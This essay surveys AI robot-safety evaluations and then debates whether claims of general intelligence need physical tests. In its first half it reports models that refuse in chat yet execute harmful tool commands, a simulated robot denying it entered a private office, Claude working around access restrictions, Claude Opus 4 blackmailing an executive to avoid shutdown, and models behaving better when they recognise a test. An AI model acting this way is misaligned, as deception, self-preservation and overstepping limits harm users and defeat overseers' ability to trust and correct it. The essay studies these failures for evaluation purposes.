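If someone asks a language model whether it's safe to leave a dishwasher open, with knives pointing up, while a toddler is in the kitchen, it will say no. Whoever wrote the question did most of the work by mentioning the knives and the toddler together. A model loading that dishwasher with a robot gets no such hint. To act safely, it has to do several things that the question doesn't test:

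1. *Notice the hazard.* Nobody announces that a toddler has come in, and the toddler may appear only at the edge of one camera image.
2. *Keep the rule in mind.* An instruction about knives may be forty actions old by the time it matters. The office agents in OSWorld 2.0 often forgot requirements over long tasks.
3. *Predict the effect of its own movements.* Lowering the door is harmless unless somebody small is standing under it.
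4. *Have the skill to avoid harm.* A robot can drop a knife that it was correctly trying to put in point down.

Chatbots mostly learn to refuse requests that would be dangerous anywhere. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the researcher Pappas says robots also have to judge when a reasonable request becomes dangerous. For example, the same instruction to pour hot water could be safe when there is a mug under the spout and dangerous when someone's hand is there.

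### The same requests with and without tools

Researchers can test whether models behave differently in text and in action without a robot. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. The models received the requests first in an ordinary chat and then with tools for doing things such as placing a trade or changing a student's grade. A program checked the models' commands against 20 rules. For example, a command was unsafe if it requested protected data or left out a required approval.

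The table shows how often each model refused in chat, and how often it issued an unsafe command for a request it had refused. The last column covers only cases in which the model's standing instructions included safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools after refusing in chat | The same, with safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 23% |
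| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 4% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the requests in chat but acted unsafely on about 150 of those. The published rates imply that both Qwen and Llama acted unsafely less often on requests they had refused in chat. Llama acted unsafely on about 23% of the requests it had refused and 48% of those it hadn't. For Qwen, the figures are 52% and 62%, so a refusal in chat was only a weak sign that it would act safely.

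Command R has the smallest gap mainly because it seldom used its tools. It issued commands for only 11% of the harmful requests, and acted unsafely in all of those cases. It also used its tools for 40% of harmless requests, while Llama used them for 83%.

One weakness of the comparison is that the second version of each request named particular tools, so the wording changed along with what the model could do. The change in wording may explain part of the gap. The five models are also much weaker than current ones, although the gap didn't obviously depend on their size.

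In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models with tools and found that a model would sometimes write that it refused a request while issuing the command that carried it out. Even with safety reminders, this happened 219 times across the six models.

One possible explanation is that training teaches a model to write refusals without teaching it to hold back from acting. Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern in each model's internal activity associated with refusing. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it prevented some unsafe commands, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

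*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) comes closest to providing evidence against a gap. It reports training models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three cases, the models also became less likely to use a tool for harmful requests while still handling harmless ones. Other models stopped using tools even for harmless requests, or produced garbled commands. This was a small pilot with one training run per case, but it suggests the gap isn't inevitable.

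### The same situations with a simulated robot

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put six everyday situations to five Claude models, once as written hypotheticals and once as tasks for a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

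The gaps are large, given how rarely the models went wrong in writing. But the researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the numbers don't estimate how often a household robot would hand a child a knife.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues say the models often failed to understand their surroundings. That could explain the knife incident, if Haiku didn't realise what the robot was holding or who was reaching for it. It doesn't explain the denials, because a model that suspects it has entered the wrong room by accident doesn't need better perception to admit it. Evidently, a model can describe how an honest robot should admit a mistake and still not admit its own. One might have expected honesty to carry over from text more easily than any other behaviour, since admitting or denying a mistake only takes a sentence.

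### Who broke the dish?

A model can also do harm when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The effects were minimal, but a test that counts only refusals would probably have missed these cases, because the problem was how Claude carried out the tasks.

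Artificial Analysis added a breakable dish to its dishwasher task for the simulated humanoid. According to Laurente-Ticong, seven of the nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke the dish at least once despite being told that it was fragile.

A model might break a dish through bad intention, through poor judgement about how to move it, or through clumsiness in carrying out a sensible choice. Nothing in the result suggests bad intention. Clumsiness seems the most likely cause, since the same models got only five ordinary dishes into the rack in 90 attempts. Reporting that a model broke something "at least once" can also make an occasional accident sound like a habit. If each model had ten independent attempts, with a 14% chance of a breakage on each, we would expect about seven models in nine to break something.

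A clumsy model can also show poor judgement, though. Someone with an arm in plaster shouldn't offer to carry a valuable vase, and a model that has just dropped several dishes has a similar reason to slow down or ask for help.

Artificial Analysis could separate these explanations with a few more experiments. It could run the same task without the warning and compare the results. The models control the robot by writing programs, so an evaluator could also check whether those programs move the arm more slowly or grip more gently when the model is told the dish is fragile. If a model takes sensible precautions and the dish still breaks, that suggests clumsiness, and giving the model a trained grasping skill should reduce the breakages. A model would show poor judgement if it kept trying after repeatedly failing to move a dish safely, when it could have asked a person to do it. Bad intention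 would become plausible if a capable model broke more dishes when it had something to gain, such as finishing a tedious job early.

The right remedy for unsafe behaviour depends on its cause. More training in refusing requests won't make a clumsy robot steadier, and giving a malicious robot better hands would make it more dangerous.

### Refusing a task and failing at it

RoboHarm tests how AI models respond to dangerous instructions on two real robot arms. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* reports that three models each received five instructions, 20 times each, and people judged every attempt as a refusal, a failure or a completion. In its 100 attempts, GPT-6 Astra refused two on safety grounds and completed 60. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 and completed 34.

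MolmoAct2, a specialised robot model that can't refuse in words, completed only six, mostly because it was bad at the tasks. Counting only completed actions would therefore make it look like the safest of the three models.

All of Fable's refusals were for one task, stabbing a baby doll. It never refused to heat a can of compressed air, which may explode, and it succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. Refusing to stab a doll is sensible even though it hurts nobody, since a robot could mistake a baby for a doll. But Fable seems to have responded more to how alarming the request sounded than to what would happen. RoboHarm used only one wording for each instruction, and other wordings might have produced different refusals. It also doesn't compare the robot arms with a chat, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from moving from text to action.

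A robot that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so evaluators also need to include useful tasks that resemble the harmful ones. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, found in two case studies that safeguards on forceful robot movements reduced both harmful and helpful contact with people's bodies. A care robot that never pushes on a person's arm, for example, won't help them put on a coat.

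### What could the model do with better tools?

Lack of skill can make a model look less dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's robotics study, the best language model completed 5.5% of its kitchen tasks when it moved the simulated arm by itself, and every model did far better with a trained controller. An evaluator who tested the model only without the controller might conclude that it could do little with a robot, harmful or otherwise.

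Many people could give a language model more ability to act in the physical world. Berman and colleagues note that trained walking controllers are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots. They also report that a general chat model with no robotics training can, on a good run, write and download its own tools and slowly walk such a robot through a maze. They think it is already plausible to use a language model to control a fixed arm in a laboratory or a light factory.

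A low success rate is also less reassuring in a safety test than in a test of usefulness. Nobody would buy a robot that puts away one plate in 18. But suppose a person wants a robot to do something harmful, needs it to succeed only once, and can keep trying. With an independent 5.5% chance on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{20} \approx 68\%$$

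Human help also affects what a model can do. Anthropic describes a pattern in its robot-dog experiments, called Project Fetch, and in its cybersecurity work, in which models first help people, then people help models, and eventually the models do most of the work themselves. A finding about what a model can do alone may therefore not hold for the same model with a helper, or for the next model.

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous is incomplete without a description of what the model had to work with, including any trained controller, the software it could download, the help it got from people, and how many attempts it could make. Evaluators should also report whether the simulator paused while the model thought, as it did when Berman and colleagues tested legged robots, because pausing makes the model look more capable than it would be in real time.

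Evaluators could make the opposite mistake and give a model equipment that hardly anyone could obtain. A reasonable compromise is to report one result for the tools that ordinary users have and another for the best tools a determined person could plausibly get. Evaluators would need to repeat the assessment when the tools improve, even if the model stays the same. The new controls that doubled GPT-6 Astra's success at standing up bottles would presumably also help it with some of RoboHarm's tasks, without making it more likely to refuse them.

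### Does the model know it's a test?

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere. But simulated kitchens often look simulated, and dolls used in place of people are usually recognisable as dolls. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual because someone is checking, or worse because nobody can get hurt.

The clearest evidence comes from digital environments. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company. It learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked it to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

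Those percentages don't prove that recognising the test made Opus behave better. As with the website and its status light, something else could have influenced both the recognition and the behaviour. For example, more careful reasoning in some runs might have made the model both more suspicious and less willing to blackmail anyone. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation.

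Anthropic came close to doing that with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system card, a safety report that Anthropic published with the model in September 2025, reports that the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When the researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. At least some of Sonnet's good behaviour in those tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them.

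Both models are more than a year old, and neither was controlling a robot. A newer model might be better at recognising a test, or might behave well whether or not it recognises one. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so evaluators can't rely on its output to tell whether it has.

Researchers could test this with robots by starting a model repeatedly from the same state in a simulated kitchen and changing only how realistic the images look. If the model handles knives more carefully when the kitchen is obviously artificial, its test scores probably overstate how safely it would behave in a real one. The researchers would have to check that the model can see the knives equally well in both versions, or they might mistake poor perception for unsafe behaviour.

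A model can also be wrong about whether its actions have real consequences. Anthropic found cases in which Claude took unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, and some involved real websites run by US government agencies.

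## Should a claim of general intelligence rest on physical tests?

Robot tests are slow, expensive and easy to misread, so a developer who thinks a system has general intelligence would presumably prefer to show it without a robot. Whether tests without robots are enough depends largely on the definition of *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI.

### Four definitions

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive (non-physical) tasks, "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile, and "Exceptional" if it reaches the 99th. They think physical ability makes a system more general but "should not be considered a necessary prerequisite"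 for AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts a theory that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. Ten abilities, such as reasoning, long-term memory and hearing, each count for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

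According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the theory also covers touch, bodily movement and motor skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave these out because they are interested in the mind itself, not in "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The closest they come to a motor test is asking the AI to move a mouse pointer quickly.

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much valuable work is physical, but the definition doesn't specify whether that work counts. Morris and colleagues guessed that OpenAI didn't mean to include robotics, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since a company can give up a line of research without changing its goal.

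ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition shares Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning. But read literally, "any skill" includes physical skills such as tying shoelaces, so it is much broader than the puzzles and games ARC Prize uses as tests.

### An expert that can't pick up a cup

A hypothetical system does every job on a computer at least as well as the leading specialists, but it can't pick up a cup with a good robot arm, even after far more practice than a person would need. The example includes a good arm and long practice so that the failure can't be blamed on poor equipment or too little training. It has to stipulate the failure because a real system this capable might train a controller for the arm.

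| Definition | Is the system AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, at a high level | Only non-physical tasks count |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, with a score of about 100% | None of the ten abilities requires hands |
| OpenAI | Unclear | It depends how much valuable work is physical |
| ARC Prize | No | People can learn to pick up a cup |

OpenAI's definition is unclear even if we know exactly what the system can do. Suppose a system outperforms people at all computer work but no physical work, in an economy where 40 people work entirely on computers and earn $90,000 each, and 60 do physical work and earn $45,000 each. Computer work is 57% of the pay but 40% of the jobs, so the system outperforms people at "most" work if we measure by pay, but not if we count jobs. If the system then halved the price of computer work, that work would be only 40% of the total by value,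 and the system would no longer count as AGI by either measure. OpenAI could avoid this second problem by specifying that value is measured before the system arrives.

A newer framework from Google DeepMind gives more reason to consider physical tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties and compares a system with a representative sample of adults on each. One faculty, generation, covers producing text, sound, thoughts and actions, including controlling a body or a robot. The framework lists touch and smell only as possible additions because their importance for intelligence is unclear.

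The imagined system's result would depend on how evaluators combined the scores. If the four kinds of output counted equally, and motor control were one of three equal parts of action, motor control would make up a twelfth of the generation score. A system at the 95th percentile on everything else and at zero on motor control would still average about 87, so its failure with the cup would have little effect on its score.

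### Why ask for a physical test?

Tan and Jaiswal, whose other arguments appeared earlier, also have an argument from consensus:

1. There is no agreed objective test for AGI, so recognising it will take a consensus among leading researchers.
2. Superhuman chess didn't produce that consensus, and neither did language models with more general knowledge than any person. Success on written tests of common sense would probably persuade some researchers but not enough.
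3. Doing a wide range of tasks in the real world, over a long period, would persuade most of them.
4. So the most convincing evidence of AGI will be physical.

Tan and Jaiswal point out that few people can pass a bar exam but billions get themselves food and shelter every day. The real world is also unpredictable. It keeps changing while a system decides what to do, and situations don't repeat exactly. They think a system that coped with this without anyone rebooting or retraining it would have to combine its abilities in a way that separate tests don't require.

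Tan and Jaiswal's 2023 argument works by elimination, but it doesn't consider long interactive tests on a computer, which can also be unpredictable and require many abilities at once. Some researchers also didn't think a claim of general intelligence had to wait for a robot. Morris and colleagues cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued that same year that the best language models were already AGI.

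It is also unclear whose consensus counts. Rapaport (2025) observes in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that some ordinary users treat language models as intelligent while some experts refuse to. He thinks that whether people take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. He may be right for questions about trust. But a consensus can form for bad reasons, and people might accept a charming robot as intelligent sooner than a competent one.

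The Turing test has no physical part. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2023, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an *embodied Turing test*, in which an artificial animal has to match a real one at perceiving and moving. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam. They argued that matching animals is most of the work of building general AI, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be much smaller.

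So far, AI has mostly developed abstract skills before physical ones. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture at a time when no language model could reliably load a dishwasher. Zador and colleagues could still be right that animal skills are the harder part. But an artificial beaver that passed their test would be good evidence of a beaver's intelligence, not of human-level generality, because beavers can't do most human jobs. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, is closer to a test of human-level generality, but it still covers only one job.

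*Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (Brown University, 2026), a notice published in April, announces a book chapter by David Watkins and the roboticist Stefanie Tellex. Watkins and Tellex accept that language models have passed the Turing test by many measures, but compare them to very sophisticated calculators for words. They conclude that language without a body is not a sufficient test of intelligence. *Substack*, Brown's notice about the accompanying newsletter, calls robotics "the grand challenge of AI".

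Watkins and Tellex want to show that language isn't *enough* for intelligence, but the elephant in their title that can't write a sonnet shows only that intelligence doesn't *require* language. Models that did almost equally well on ARC Prize's first written puzzles did very differently on its games, which is good evidence that language isn't enough. But those games don't involve robots, so if conversation is too weak a test, a test with actions and consequences on a computer could fix that.

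Pothos and Widdows give a historical reason to be suspicious of definitions of intelligence that leave out physical skill. The 1854 report that led to Britain's civil service exams called for separating "mechanical and intellectual labour", and the exams equated intellectual labour with writing. They write that under such exams, the person who can describe a broken boiler and order the parts counts as more intelligent than the person who mends it. Turing drew much the same line between physical and intellectual capacities.

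A test that excludes physical jobs also excludes a lot of thinking. Mending a boiler, for example, involves working out what is wrong, noticing that a valve feels loose, and changing the plan when a bolt shears off. Evaluators could keep most of this thinking in the test by having the system direct a person's hands, provided that the person didn't do the diagnosis.

### Why not make it compulsory?

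The simplest objection to requiring physical tests is that paralysis does not make people less intelligent. If failing to pick up a cup disqualified a system from having general intelligence, it should disqualify paralysed people too. Turing thought nobody should worry much about a machine's lack of legs or eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

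A defender of physical tests can reply that paralysis takes away the equipment for movement but leaves the ability to use it. In 2012, Leigh Hochberg and colleagues described a woman who had been unable to use her limbs for almost 15 years after a stroke. Using a brain implant to control a robot arm, she picked up a bottle of coffee and drank from it. The imagined system fails even though it already has an arm.

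That reply doesn't work for every disability. People with apraxia, which often follows a stroke, have working muscles and know what they want to do, but can't carry out familiar movements properly. Nobody should conclude from this that they lack general intelligence, so a failed physical test isn't enough to deny it, even when the equipment works. The failure may still be informative. If a robot knocks over the cup because its model didn't keep track of the cup's position, the same weakness will probably cause trouble in office work.

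The objection is also a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues. Their score leaves out the quality of sensors but gives seeing and hearing 10% each, so a blind professor could get at most 90%. They might answer that they are testing how the mind processes images, not how good the eyes are. But motor control also involves a great deal of processing, so they need to defend their line between mind and equipment more fully.

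A second objection is that motor skill can come from a separate system. Burnell and colleagues say that carrying out an action well is partly separable from deciding which action to take. In Artificial Analysis's test, the same controller kept the humanoid balanced whichever language model directed it. If a claim of general intelligence rested on physical tests, a model could qualify because someone installed better balancing software, which would be odd.

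Burnell and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools and modules, partly because the human brain has modules too. They admit that this awkwardly makes a person with a calculator count as more intelligent than the same person without one. For physical tasks, I would put more weight on whether the separate skill is general.

We can learn little about an AI system from a controller it uses that can lift only cups. If the controller could learn to handle anything, it would supply much of the ability the physical test was meant to measure. The system and its controller also have to work together, and in Anthropic's kitchen tests the language models often made a trained controller perform worse by overruling it.

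The third objection is that tests designed around a human body favour human-like systems. Cups and teapots are made for human hands, so a dolphin would fail any test that involved using them, however intelligent it was. The models in Robots' Last Exam did better with floating grippers than with a robot shaped more like a person. Tan and Jaiswal openly assume that AGI has to work in the human world, which is reasonable if the aim is a useful household robot. To measure intelligence more broadly, evaluators could let developers choose the body and judge only the result, such as whether the coffee is in the cup and none has spilled.

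Together, these objections count against requiring a physical test for every claim of general intelligence. But a developer who claims that a system can do anything a person can should still have to show that it can do physical things.

### The "AGI era"

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared the "AGI era". ARC Prize had tested the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and described the result as meaningful progress, but declined to call the model AGI.

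Neither side disputed Astra's scores on the games. ARC Prize's stated reasons were about how much narrower the games are than the real world, and didn't include the lack of a body. ARC Prize is considering testing open-ended innovation next, as well as whether AI can improve itself. Its definition covers every human skill, but its plans don't mention robots.

Some of the disagreement concerns facts that nobody had established. Brockman had helped write OpenAI's economic definition, which also appears in Brockman and Sutskever's *The OpenAI Mission*. If he was using it in September, his claim implies that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, or that such systems are close. Researchers could check that by giving Astra and people the same work. The results on office tasks, where Astra missed more than a quarter of the available credit, suggest some caution. ARC Prize's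 doubts also involve the factual question of whether Astra learns other unfamiliar skills as efficiently as it learned the games.

The remaining questions concern definitions. Even complete information about Astra wouldn't settle whether AGI means doing valuable work or learning any human skill, or whether physical work counts. "Efficiently" could refer to moves or to cost. Astra needed fewer moves than people, but its run cost hundreds of dollars per game, while ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy on one. An AGI "era" is also vaguer than an AGI system, because someone could announce the era without thinking that any particular model had met the definition.

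One way to separate the two parts is to imagine that both sides watch Astra attempt a thousand varied tasks and agree on every score. Any remaining disagreement is about definitions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes a similar earlier dispute over a 2023 claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. People largely agreed about what the model had done, but not about whether it counted.

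Aguilera Briones also tested the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under only one of five families of definition. It failed under three and was undecided under the economic one, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and newer models might change some results, but the exercise shows how much the answer can depend on the definition.

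That choice can also be worth money. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has made billions without being intelligent. ARC Prize also has an interest, because it builds tests of what AI can't yet do and needs there to be something left to test. Neither interest makes a definition wrong, but both are reasons to settle on a definition before seeing the results.

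### What each definition would have evaluators test

Under Morris and colleagues' definition, evaluators would need a large and changing collection of non-physical tasks, but no robot. They would compare the system's scores with those of adults who have the relevant skills. The tasks should include learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help, and open-ended work that people have to judge. Lacking one ordinary non-physical ability can be enough to deny a system a level, so evaluators should spend much of their time looking for failures.

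Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires tests of all ten abilities. Some would have to run over several days, because evaluators might test long-term memory by asking on Tuesday what the user said on Monday. Evaluators would switch off web search when testing knowledge. They would also report all ten scores, since a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory. The tests would cover the physical world only through questions, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

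To test a system against OpenAI's definition, evaluators could draw a random sample of paid work from the whole economy and hire people to do the same tasks. Judges would compare the results without knowing who had produced them. The evaluators would have to decide beforehand whether to weight the sample by pay or by hours. They would also have to record any human help, because the definition requires systems to be "highly autonomous". The sample should include physical work, such as wiring a house or bathing a patient, unless OpenAI excludes it. In that case, OpenAI should claim only that its system outperforms people at most valuable *computer* work.

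ARC Prize's definition requires the broadest set of tests, covering unfamiliar skills of every kind, including physical ones. Adults have decades of practice using their hands, so to compare them fairly with an AI, evaluators could give both the same remote-controlled arm, which neither had used before, with the same camera images and instructions. They could then count how many attempts each needed to learn to open an unfamiliar latch, and later to pick up a cup. If most of the people also failed to pick up the cup, the evaluators should use a better arm, because the AI's failure might be due to the equipment.
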